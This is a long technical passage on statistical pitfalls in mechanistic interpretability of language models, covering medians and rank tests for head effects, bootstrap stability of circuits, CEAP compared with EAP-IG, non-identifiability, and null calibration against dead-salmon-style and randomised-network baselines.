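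Wu and colleagues checked the pattern on three tasks in two models. It generally held, although many correlations were not statistically significant, often because nearly every pair in a template scored well. In a task about comparing years, the absolute gap rose with the size of the model's response only over the lower 70% of the range.

They conclude that the variation between prompts is "largely benign". That is convincing for scores like 20 or 80, but less so for the wide interquartile range in the 2024 paper, because a few near-zero denominators cannot move the quartiles much. Their analysis also suggests a real difference between prompts. When the model's response is weak, importance is spread over more connections, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it. This matters if the researcher wants to explain what the model does when it is nearly undecided.

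Wu and colleagues recommend averaging before dividing, but this can hide errors that cancel. A circuit that reproduces 150% of the behaviour on half the prompts and 50% on the other half would get a perfect score if the prompts had equal denominators. Reporting the absolute gap for each prompt alongside the overall share would reveal these errors.

### What the median and the rank-based tests measure

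Researchers who suspect outliers often use the median or a rank-based test. These are less sensitive to extreme items because they measure something other than the population mean.

- The **median** estimates the effect on a typical prompt, with half of all prompts above it and half below.
- The **trimmed mean** estimates the average over the middle of the distribution. A 20% trimmed mean drops the lowest 20% and the highest 20% of the effects and averages the rest.
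- The **sign test** counts positive and negative effects and tests whether the two are equally common in the population. It ignores their size.
- The **Wilcoxon signed-rank test** ranks the effects by absolute size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative ones. Its null hypothesis is that the effects are distributed symmetrically around zero. The matching estimate is the median of the averages of all pairs of items.

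The table applies them to heads H and J and two more invented heads, K and L. Head K has a moderate effect on 11 of the 50 prompts. Head L is like head H, except that its tiny effects have mixed signs.

| Head | Effects on 50 prompts | Mean | Median | 20% trimmed mean | t-test p | Sign test p | Wilcoxon p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 5 on 2, 0.02 on 48 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
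| J | 0.20 on 25, 0.10 on 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| K | 1 on 11, 0.02 on 20, −0.02 on 19 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| L | 5 on 2, 0.02 on 24, −0.02 on 24 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

Head H easily passes both rank-based tests because all 50 of its effects are positive. The direction is consistent, but that consistency comes from effects of 0.02, which are too small to matter. A researcher who uses one of these tests to guard against outliers should therefore report the median next to the p-value.

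The signs of such tiny effects may also be unreliable. Repeated runs of a model on the same text should give identical results, but on some hardware they differ slightly. When Saha Roy repeated one computation six times, the model's preference varied with a standard deviation of 0.046. Noise of that size would make the sign of a 0.02 effect nearly random.

Both rank-based tests would almost always indicate a negative effect for the head that lowers the logit difference on 98% of prompts. This is correct for a typical prompt, but they are not tests of the population mean, which is zero.

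The sign test and the Wilcoxon test have the same lowest two-sided p-value as random sign reversal, 2/2ⁿ for n items, so they too need at least 16 items to pass Bonferroni correction over 1,600 heads. The minimum is 13 items for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 20 for 16,384 features. To pass the sign test over 1,600 heads, all the effects must have the same sign with 16 items, and at least 40 must with 50 items.

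The sign test normally excludes items with an effect of exactly zero from n. This matters for sparse-autoencoder features, which are inactive on most text. If a feature is active on only 10 of 200 prompts and ablating it changes nothing on the other 190, the test has 10 usable items and cannot pass.

If the effects follow a bell curve, ignoring their size reduces power. For small effects and large samples, the sign test needs about 57% more items than a t-test, and the Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more. If the distribution has heavy tails, both can need fewer items than a t-test.

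A sign test works well for simple comparisons where each item has a clear winner. Saha Roy used one to compare the top eight heads with eight random heads in each trace. For first letters, ablating the top eight removed more of the model's preference than ablating the random eight in 95 of 100 traces. Each trace counted once, so traces with near-zero denominators could not dominate the result.

### Heads that act on only some prompts

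Head K has a median effect of 0.02 and fails the sign test, but its effect of 1 on 11 of the 50 prompts could be what a researcher is looking for. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", would probably show the same pattern in a screen over ordinary text, since few sentences contain a sequence to continue. Ranking heads by their medians would drop every head that acts on fewer than half the prompts.

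In the clinical coding study, head 39 of layer 38 ranked seventh for choices between a code and a similar one named earlier. In a later test on 1,365 such choices, ablating it had a median effect of 0.00 but a mean effect of 0.12, and the effect exceeded 0.1 on 42% of them. Noise between runs could explain only a small part of that 42%. If the noise follows a bell curve with the standard deviation that Saha Roy measured, a head with no real effect would still show an effect above 0.1 on about 6% of the choices.

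Saha Roy also blocked this head from attending to the earlier mentions of the similar code. On the choices where the head's effect exceeded 0.1, this removed a median of 89% of the effect. Blocking the same number of tokens in mentions of other codes removed almost none of the effect. This makes it very unlikely that a few odd items produced the mean of 0.12, even though the median is zero.

The mean is the right summary for such a head if the claim concerns its average contribution over all prompts of this kind. The cost is a larger sample. If a head has the same effect on a share f of prompts and none on the rest, its standardised effect size is

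d = √( f / (1 − f) )

This doesn't depend on how large the effect is. Any variation among the prompts on which the head acts lowers d further. The sample-size formula for 80% power then gives:

| Share of prompts on which the head acts | d | Items for one test | Items with Bonferroni over 1,600 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 8 | 25 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 31 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 71 | 226 |
| 4% | 0.20 | 188 | 601 |
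| 2% | 0.14 | 385 | 1,228 |

The figures in the lower rows are approximate, because a sample may contain only a handful of the prompts on which the head acts. A researcher who can predict which prompts those are can avoid the large samples by screening only prompts of that kind. For head K, this would raise d from about 0.5 to a very high value and the median to 1.

### Plots and checks that tell the cases apart

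No single summary statistic separates all four heads in the earlier table. Heads H and K have the same mean and median, but a plot with one dot per prompt shows how they differ. Head H has two dots far from the rest, while head K has two clusters.

Nobody can inspect 1,600 such plots carefully. A scatter plot of each head's mean against its median shows which heads need a closer look. Heads with similar effects on every prompt, such as head J, lie near the diagonal. Heads H, K and L lie far from it because their means are large and their medians are close to zero. The researcher can draw the dot plots for heads like these.

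Colouring the dots in the dot plots by template shows whether a cluster comes from a single sentence pattern. Plotting each effect against the intact logit difference shows whether the extreme values occur where the intact model gave the two answers nearly equal logits. If the effect is a ratio and its values spread out as the logit difference nears zero, this suggests that the small denominator is the cause.

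A leave-out check measures how much a mean depends on its extreme items. The researcher removes the item with the largest absolute effect, recomputes the mean, and then repeats this with the next largest.

| Head | Mean | Without the largest item | Without the two largest | Share of the total from those two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 91% |
| J | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 5% |
| K | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 18% |
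| L | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

Removing the largest effects shrinks almost any mean, so the reduced means are a diagnostic and shouldn't replace the original estimate. With templated prompts, the researcher should also leave out all the prompts from one template at a time. If all 11 of head K's large effects came from one template, removing two of them would barely change the mean, but removing the template would eliminate the mean effect.

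These checks show that a few items drive head H's mean, but not why. The two prompts may contain a mistake, such as an answer that the model splits into two tokens, so that the logit difference scores only a fragment of the word. Or they may belong to a rare kind of prompt on which the head does matter. Reading them is the quickest way to find out. If they have something in common, the researcher can write new prompts with that property and measure the head on those. Two prompts out of 50 give only a rough estimate of how common such cases are, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 14%. For head K's 11 prompts, the interval is 12% to 36%.

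## Do the same components come out when the items change?

Leaving out one or two items shows how much a single head's mean depends on them. But a screen selects a set of heads, and that set can change from sample to sample even when no item is extreme. The direct check is to run the whole screen again on new prompts. A researcher without enough new prompts can approximate this with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing one.

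### Resampling the items

The researcher draws n items at random, with replacement, from the table of n items. Some items appear twice or more, and about 37% don't appear at all. The researcher recomputes every head's mean on the drawn items, selects heads by the same rule as before, and repeats this at least 100 times. If the per-item effects are stored, this needs no further runs of the model. If the prompts were built from templates, each draw should take a template with all its prompts, as in a power simulation.

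In the six-item table for heads A, B and C, head C has the largest mean in roughly 60% of resamples, and head A does in the rest.

The Jaccard index compares two whole sets of components by dividing the number they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two lists of ten heads have eight in common, they contain 12 different heads in total, so the index is 8/12, or 0.67.

| Heads shared by two lists of ten | Jaccard index |
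|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.33 |

A hundred resamples give 4,950 pairs of sets, and the usual summary is the mean index over all pairs.

The index depends on how much of the model the sets cover. Two random sets of 40 heads out of 1,600 share one head on average, which gives an index of about 0.013. Two random sets of 800 heads share 400 on average, which gives about 0.33.

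Bootstrap samples also agree with each other more than new samples would, because heads whose means are high by chance in the original sample tend to have high means in its resamples too. Suppose none of the 1,600 heads has any effect, and all have the same spread and vary independently. The 40 heads with the largest means in one sample would be unrelated to the top 40 in a new sample, but two bootstrap resamples of the same data would share about seven of their top 40, for an index of about 0.10.

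### How a cutoff turns small changes into different sets

The table shows the mean effects of five invented heads in two samples. The screen keeps the top three, shown with asterisks.

| Head | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.90* | 0.88* |
| N | 0.52* | 0.49 |
| P | 0.50* | 0.52* |
| Q | 0.49 | 0.51* |
| R | 0.48 | 0.47 |

No mean changes by more than 0.03, and the two columns correlate at 0.99. But the selected sets share only two of the four heads that appear in either set, so the Jaccard index is 0.5. A rule that kept every head with a mean of at least 0.50 would select the same two sets. If the screen kept only the top head, the index would be 1, because the gap between M and the other heads is much larger than the changes between samples.

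Circuit searches can amplify such changes. After choosing the highest-scoring edges, many methods remove any that don't connect to the rest of the circuit, so if a borderline edge misses the cutoff, others that scored well can be removed too.

### How stable are circuits under resampling?

Méloux and colleagues measured this agreement in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a Meta model with about a billion parameters) and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions. They used three standard tasks: the name task that Wang and colleagues studied; subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb; and Greater-Than, in which it has to complete a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1342 to the year 13" with a later year.

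They first computed the exact per-item effects of single edges in GPT-2 small. The experiment evidently covered both the name task and Greater-Than, since the paper has a plot for each and mentions both in its limitations, although the body text describes only the name task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean, a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.5. With attribution patching, the CV was often above 1.

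An edge with a CV of 0.5 is easy to detect but much harder to rank. If two edges have uncorrelated effects whose means differ by 10%, a planned test needs about 390 prompts to tell them apart at a CV of 0.5, and about 1,570 at a CV of 1.

Méloux and colleagues tested whole circuits by repeating the full search on each of 100 bootstrap datasets. They scored edges with EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between two matched prompts. They also repeated the search on new datasets of the same general kind and, for two of the tasks, on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between circuits.

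| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
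| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| **Reported mean** | | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.799** |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on verb agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge, and excluding that score lowers the bootstrap mean to 0.50. The three reported means also cover different sets of cases. Over the five cases with all three kinds of resampling, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

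Bootstrap datasets surprisingly give less agreement (0.561) than new ones (0.790). New datasets contain sampling noise too, so bootstrap samples of the same size should agree at least as well. It is therefore doubtful that the gap arises, as Méloux and colleagues suggest, because individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. The two sets of runs probably differed in some other way, such as the size of the starting dataset. On the name task, for example, circuits in Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs but on only 15% in the runs with new datasets. The difference between 0.561 and 0.790 is thus not a clean measure of sampling noise.

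### When the analysis changes too

The selected set can also change when the items stay the same. For Greater-Than in the instruction-trained Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the analysis with a reference circuit, and one version had an index of only 0.086. It differed from the reference by taking each edge's median score over prompts instead of the sum, and by replacing activations with those from a corrupted prompt instead of with an average.

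The sizes of the circuits help separate the effects of these two changes. The reference circuit has 28 edges and the median-based circuit has 10, so an index of 0.086 means that they share 3. Another version, which changed only the replacement, found 16 edges with an index of 0.571, so all 16 must be in the reference circuit. The median-based circuit can therefore share at most 3 edges with this version, which limits their index to 3/23, or 0.13. Changing the sum to a median alone produced almost complete disagreement. As with heads H and J, the median and the mean can rank components differently, so more prompts would not necessarily increase the overlap between these two circuits.

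Varying the resampling and several analytic choices at once produced 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable, but stress that this figure is tentative. In their own bootstrap results, only the circuit with one edge reaches 0.8.

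A fixed threshold is stricter for small circuits than for large ones. Replacing one edge in a circuit of k edges gives an index of (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 0.75 for 7 edges and 0.98 for 100. The index also counts a weak edge near the cutoff as much as the strongest edge, so a circuit could fail even if its strongest edges stay the same and only weak ones change. A method that makes the same mistake on every dataset, however, would pass.

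### Reducing the noise in the scores

Some of the disagreement comes from the approximation used to score edges. EAP-IG moves the input in small steps from one prompt to its matched prompt, then multiplies the average gradient across those steps by the total change in an edge's value. Every step gets the same weight, even if the edge's value changes much more in some steps than in others.

Wu and colleagues propose a method called CEAP that multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step and adds up the products. The table shows why this matters, using a three-step example from their proof.

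| Edge | Change at each step | Gradient at each step | True contribution | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 1, 0.33 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Edge 1 changes most at the step where it has no influence on the output. EAP-IG counts that change toward edge 1's score and wrongly ranks it above edge 2. Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP always gets this order right when the output is a sum of separate contributions. Language models are more complicated, so they also tested CEAP in practice.

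The comparison of CEAP with EAP-IG used GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two models from the openly released Pythia family, with the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. The researchers drew four subsets of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts per task, found a circuit on each subset, and computed the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. They treated each template separately. CEAP's circuits agreed with each other as much as or more than EAP-IG's did, but they were not consistently better at reproducing the model's behaviour. A method could reach perfect agreement by choosing the same edges whatever the task, but CEAP's circuits reproduced the behaviour well enough to rule this out.

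CEAP reduces the variation that the approximation adds, but it can't remove real differences between prompts, which were already substantial in the exact effects that Méloux and colleagues computed.

### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues also asked why rephrasing a prompt changes the circuit. They took 1,000 verb-agreement prompts from a mixture of templates, such as "The [noun] from the [noun]" and "The [noun] that the [noun]", and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups according to template. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost nothing with those in the other group. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

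Two tasks about Python code gave less extreme results. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on them, including some that other researchers had trained with most weights set to zero in the hope of getting simpler circuits. The mean Jaccard index between circuits for different templates was 0.21 to 0.38 on one task and 0.32 to 0.45 on the other. These circuits contained about 5.2% of each model's edges, and random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03. The circuits therefore overlapped much more than chance would produce, but they were far from identical.

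Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because a task can be phrased in countless ways. They add that changing a circuit found on some templates may have unexpected effects on others. In one example, the circuits for two verb-agreement prompts from different templates had an index of 0.126. When they ran one prompt with only the other prompt's circuit active and all remaining edges fixed at their values on a corrupted prompt, the model favoured the wrong verb form.

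This result shows that the circuit failed to transfer, but not that it pushed the model towards the wrong verb form. The corrupted prompt calls for the opposite form, so a circuit that did nothing would probably also leave the model favouring the wrong one. In the reverse test, the borrowed circuit worked fairly well, giving a difference of 0.26 between the probabilities of right and wrong verbs, compared with 0.34 for the prompt's own circuit and 0.35 for the full model.

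### Do circuits with different parts do the same work?

Two circuits with low overlap have different parts, but those parts may do the same job. Comparing the circuits' overall errors is not enough to find out, because circuits that all fail can have similar errors. In the instruction-trained Llama model, for example, six of the seven circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for the name task disagreed with the full model on 69% to 72% of prompts, although some of them shared few edges.

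Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran a more direct test. In their task, the model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and has to repeat the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, based on the models' training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they generated three independent samples and searched for a circuit on each, using 1,050 sequences per search. Across five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

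The table's chance column gives the approximate index for two random circuits of the average size. The last column gives a circuit's accuracy on a different sample from the same condition, divided by its accuracy on its own sample.

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Chance | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 | 0.998 |
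| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 | 1.017 |

In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Most of the disagreement between circuits came from drawing a new sample, since changing the band lowered the index by only 0.013 to 0.032. But each circuit worked about as well on new samples as on its own sample.

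Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested edges that appeared in the circuit for only one of the five conditions. If these edges worked specifically on rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. The researchers added them to the edges common to all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition in which the edges had appeared.

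They also found that repeated searches can be usefully combined by keeping the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions. Edges common to all five reached only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. If the model has several routes to the same answer and each search keeps different ones, requiring an edge to appear every time discards routes the circuit needs.

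To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers either to copy a token from the prompt or to recall a memorised pairing, depending on the prompt's first token. Ablation confirmed that six models used different groups of components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule had an index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

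The way a circuit is tested can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than with the selected connections alone. For their transfer results, they used the stricter test of keeping only the selected connections.

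These results support the view that many different circuits can do the copying task, with some exceptions. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. A smaller study of verb agreement also found broad transfer between bands, although in one of the five models the circuit did better, by a statistically significant margin, on the band used to find it.

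Two circuits with similar accuracy also don't necessarily get the same items right. In all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of items. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement between two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) allows for chance agreement, and its result is much less reassuring. It varied both the prompts and the analysis, including the kind of ablation, the output measure and the size cutoff. Agreement between the circuits' behaviour, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.0146, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The circuits were still more stable than random circuits of the same size, so they carried some information. These findings may be compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who kept the search method fixed, but they show that circuits for one task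 cannot be assumed to be interchangeable.

Whether unstable edges matter also depends on what the researcher does with them. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits of sparse-autoencoder features to build vectors that change a model's behaviour. Two searches with different examples produced two sets of edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. But the resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions), and changed behaviour in similar ways. The method averages over many features, so swapping a few edges makes little difference. The vectors may therefore be reliable even if a claim about a particular edge is not.

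### Which disagreements can more items cure?

Two searches can find different components because they used too few items, because the model uses different components for different prompts, or because several sets of components explain the behaviour equally well. Only the first of these problems reliably disappears as the sample grows.

Heads F and G from the earlier example show how this happens. Their mean effects differ by 0.05, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1 across items. If only one of them can make the cutoff, the one with the larger sample mean is selected.

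| Items in each sample | F ranks above G | Two samples choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 43% |
| 400 | 84% | 27% |
| 1,600 | 98% | 4% |
| 6,400 | above 99.9% | below 0.1% |

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found this pattern in vision models, where agreement between circuits rose steadily with the number of images. Using more items also averages out random errors in approximate scores, but it does not remove errors that recur on every item, such as the excess credit EAP-IG gives to edge 1 in the three-step example.

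Adding prompts helps less when the model uses different components for different prompts. Suppose head S has an effect of 1 on prompts from one template and 0 on prompts from another, while head T has the opposite pattern. In an equal mixture of the two templates, both heads have a mean effect of 0.5, so a screen with a cutoff of 0.4 and enough prompts will reliably select both, although the model never uses both on the same prompt. If another researcher's prompts are 80% from the first template, S has a mean of 0.8 and T has a mean of 0.2, so the same cutoff selects only S. Adding prompts in the same proportions makes each researcher's result more stable but doesn't make the two results agree. The researchers have to screen each template separately to find the cause, and they need more templates to make a claim about the whole task.

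When several sets of components explain the behaviour equally well, the data cannot identify a single correct one, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Suppose heads U and V can each do a job alone. A search that removes components one at a time may remove U first, because V still does the job, and must then keep V. If it tries removing V first, it keeps U instead. The two results share no heads, but both reproduce the behaviour.

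Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an earlier study that listed every possible circuit in small networks trained on logic functions. The study found multiple circuits that reproduced the same network without error, and their number grew quickly with network size.

Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because sampling noise can also produce them. Stable results don't rule out non-identifiability either. With enough items, a search that always tries heads in the same order may return V every time, giving a Jaccard index of 1, even though U would work just as well. The researcher can look for the alternative by excluding V and rerunning the search, then ablate U and V together to see whether the behaviour disappears.

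## Why can a corrected screen still name the wrong components?

A list of heads can replicate on new prompts and pass a Bonferroni correction, yet still consist mostly of heads that have little to do with the task. A correction limits how often a screen rejects a true null hypothesis. In most screens, the null hypothesis is that a head's mean effect is exactly zero, and this can be false for reasons unrelated to the task.

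Suppose head W makes the model slightly more confident in whichever token it already favours. In the sentence about the drink, the model favours Mary, so ablating W lowers the logit difference, by 0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 200 prompts, the mean drop is about 7 standard errors from zero, and W passes a Bonferroni correction over 1,600 heads. W does affect the answer, so this isn't a false positive. But W would have the same effect on questions about capital cities, so a researcher who lists it among the heads that identify who received the drink has named the wrong component.

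Heads like W can fill a list even when the correction works as intended. If 10 of 1,600 heads serve the task and 300 others resemble W, a BH screen at 0.05 with plenty of prompts will declare about 323 heads. About 13 of them, or 4%, have no effect, which is within the 5% limit. Only 10, or 3%, serve the task. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* states that family-wise and false-discovery corrections both keep the same underlying test and only limit the number of random findings.

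### The dead salmon

Correction works well when there are no real effects to find. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They tested whether the signal in each voxel (a small block of the image) was higher while a photograph was showing than during rest. With an uncorrected cutoff of 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels, 16 of the 8,064 voxels passed, several in a cluster inside the brain cavity. No voxels passed when they controlled either the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, even at 0.25.

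A cutoff of 0.001 gives about eight false positives on average in 8,064 tests. Standard processing also blurs the image, so neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, and false positives tend to form clusters that look like a real region.

A dead fish does not respond to photographs, so every positive in the salmon scan was a false positive, the kind of error that corrections are designed to limit. But Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, consider an exactly zero response unlikely anywhere in a living brain's grey matter. An exactly zero effect is also unlikely for a head in a trained model. In the journal article on the salmon, Bennett and colleagues add that correction does not fix other statistical problems, such as slow drift in the scanner's signal.

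### Measuring heads where nothing is being decided

The salmon is an example of null calibration, which is running the whole analysis where the effect is absent and counting what it still reports. Saha Roy did this with the clinical coding study's data. In each of the 100 reasoning traces, Saha Roy picked 20 random positions in ordinary prose, at least eight tokens from any diagnosis code, and drew a random letter for each. Saha Roy then treated that letter as the model's choice and measured every head's effect on the model's preference for it over the other letters. The median preference was −4.95, compared with +6.02 where the model was actually choosing the first letter of a code.

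The model was not choosing a code at these positions, yet BH at 0.05 declared 309 heads positive and 282 negative, together 37% of all heads. Saha Roy attributes this to some heads sharpening or flattening the model's preferences among letters in general. Such a head shifts any letter's score consistently, so a test on 100 traces can detect even a slight shift. Some of these effects were also fairly large. The top 16 heads averaged 0.16 logits at the irrelevant positions, compared with 0.26 at real first-letter choices.

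Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect at irrelevant positions before testing the head. As a check, Saha Roy repeated the analysis with half of the irrelevant positions in place of the real choices and the other half as the baseline. No heads were significant in either direction after BH correction.

This check shows that the test doesn't produce discoveries when the true difference is zero, but not that the subtraction removes every generic effect from the real choices. Suppose head W widens all gaps between letters by 2%. At a real choice, where the preference is about +6, its effect is about 0.12. At an irrelevant position, the random letter trails by about 5, so W lowers it further, with an effect of about −0.10. Subtracting gives 0.22, which nearly doubles W's score instead of cancelling it. The check can't detect this because W has the same effect in both halves.

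Two other results suggest that the problem did not determine which heads ranked highest. The ten heads with the largest effects before subtraction kept their ranks afterwards. Copying the top eight heads' outputs into another patient's text restored most of the original choice, while copying those of eight random heads restored none. Heads that only sharpen preferences would have strengthened the other patient's letter instead.

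After the subtraction, 429 positive and 546 negative heads remained for the first-letter choice. The negative effects were probably real too, since ablating the eight most negative heads raised the model's preference by 36%. Significance therefore could not narrow the heads to a small set, so Saha Roy chose the set by effect size. The top head had a mean effect of 0.91 logits, the 13th had 0.18 and the 59th had 0.06.

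### When the p-values are wrong

The coding study also tried two methods that failed outright. One computed p-values with the bootstrap and produced the 13 discoveries on pure noise. A bootstrap p-value depends on how many resampled means fall on the other side of zero from the original mean. If none of 1,000 resamples do, the p-value is zero, which passes any correction. Among 1,600 heads with no effect, about three would get a p-value of zero by chance. Adding one to the count, as permutation tests do, prevents p-values of zero, but the lowest possible p-value is then usually too high to pass correction across 1,600 heads.

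The other failure was the abandoned score based on the direction of a head's output. The score used a fixed direction, the average of the vectors that represent the document's correct codes. Saha Roy tested it in 800 trials where there was nothing to find. BH at a 10% false discovery rate should have selected no heads in at least 90% of the trials, but it selected at least one in all 800.

Every head's output leans consistently towards or away from any direction a researcher might pick, even a meaningless one. A head with no role therefore has a nonzero average score, and adding items makes that average more statistically significant. A later round of the project used the same score and selected no heads for the median document, so the test evidently changed between rounds.

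The score also produced a result that replicated well but was misleading. Head 17 of layer 27 was among the top 20 heads in 42 of the 100 documents, compared with an average of 1.25 expected by chance for any given head. When Saha Roy later measured causal effects on the first letter, that head ranked 128th, and the other recurring head, in layer 11, ranked 364th.

A better comparison for such scores preserves the head's general alignment with all tokens and removes only the relationship of interest. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) measures whether a head's output at a token points in the same direction as that token's own value vector, which holds the information the head can read from the token. Vectors inside a transformer often share a general direction, so the study also computes the output's similarity to the value vector of a random earlier token, then averages the difference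 between the two similarities. This cancels any alignment common to all tokens, although other sources of shared direction remain, according to the study.

The same study uses different comparisons for other measurements. It tests whether heads pay unusual attention to the first token by comparing that token with the next three. It judges whether the largest number in a vector is unusually large by comparing it with a rough estimate of the largest value expected among that many random numbers. For the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 small vector, that estimate is about 3.6 standard deviations, so a largest value of 3.5 would be unremarkable.

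### Comparison with randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the fish experiment with a language model. Its simplest example uses BERT with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's vectors over the words of each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in those averages correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal vectors, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

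The paper calls this the easy case because a standard correction should remove such weak correlations. The harder cases are effects far above chance but no larger than those in a randomised network.

With a large enough sample, a corrected screen can name components even in a network that has learned nothing. A network with random weights still gives different vectors to "awful" and "superb", so some of its internal directions will have a small real correlation with sentiment. If that correlation is 0.1, it lies 1.7 standard errors from zero with 300 sentences and 10 with 10,000. A corrected test on the larger sample would declare it significant.

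The paper therefore proposes a test against randomised networks:

1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each copy and record its score.
4. Calculate the p-value as (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

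The researchers tried this with probes on three properties, using 100 randomised copies each time.

| Property | Model | Randomised part | Layers that beat the randomised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | BERT | All weights | None |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | All weights | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | All weights except the word vectors at the input | Final layers |

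For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, so a test against chance would have declared all of them significant. But they failed to beat the randomised copies. A probe's success here is poor evidence of anything learned, because a probe gets a similar result from a random mixture of the input words. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and the gap between the trained and randomised models did widen in the later layers.

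In the experiment on places, the input vectors for place names already explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly above the input level, and by the end of the network they were clearly ahead of the random ones. Comparing the layers with chance would have credited them with information that was already in the input.

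Even when the randomisation covers all the weights, a test at 0.05 still gives a false positive up to 5% of the time, so the paper goes too far in stating that no artefacts of this type can remain. Someone who tests many components this way still has to correct for the number of components tested.

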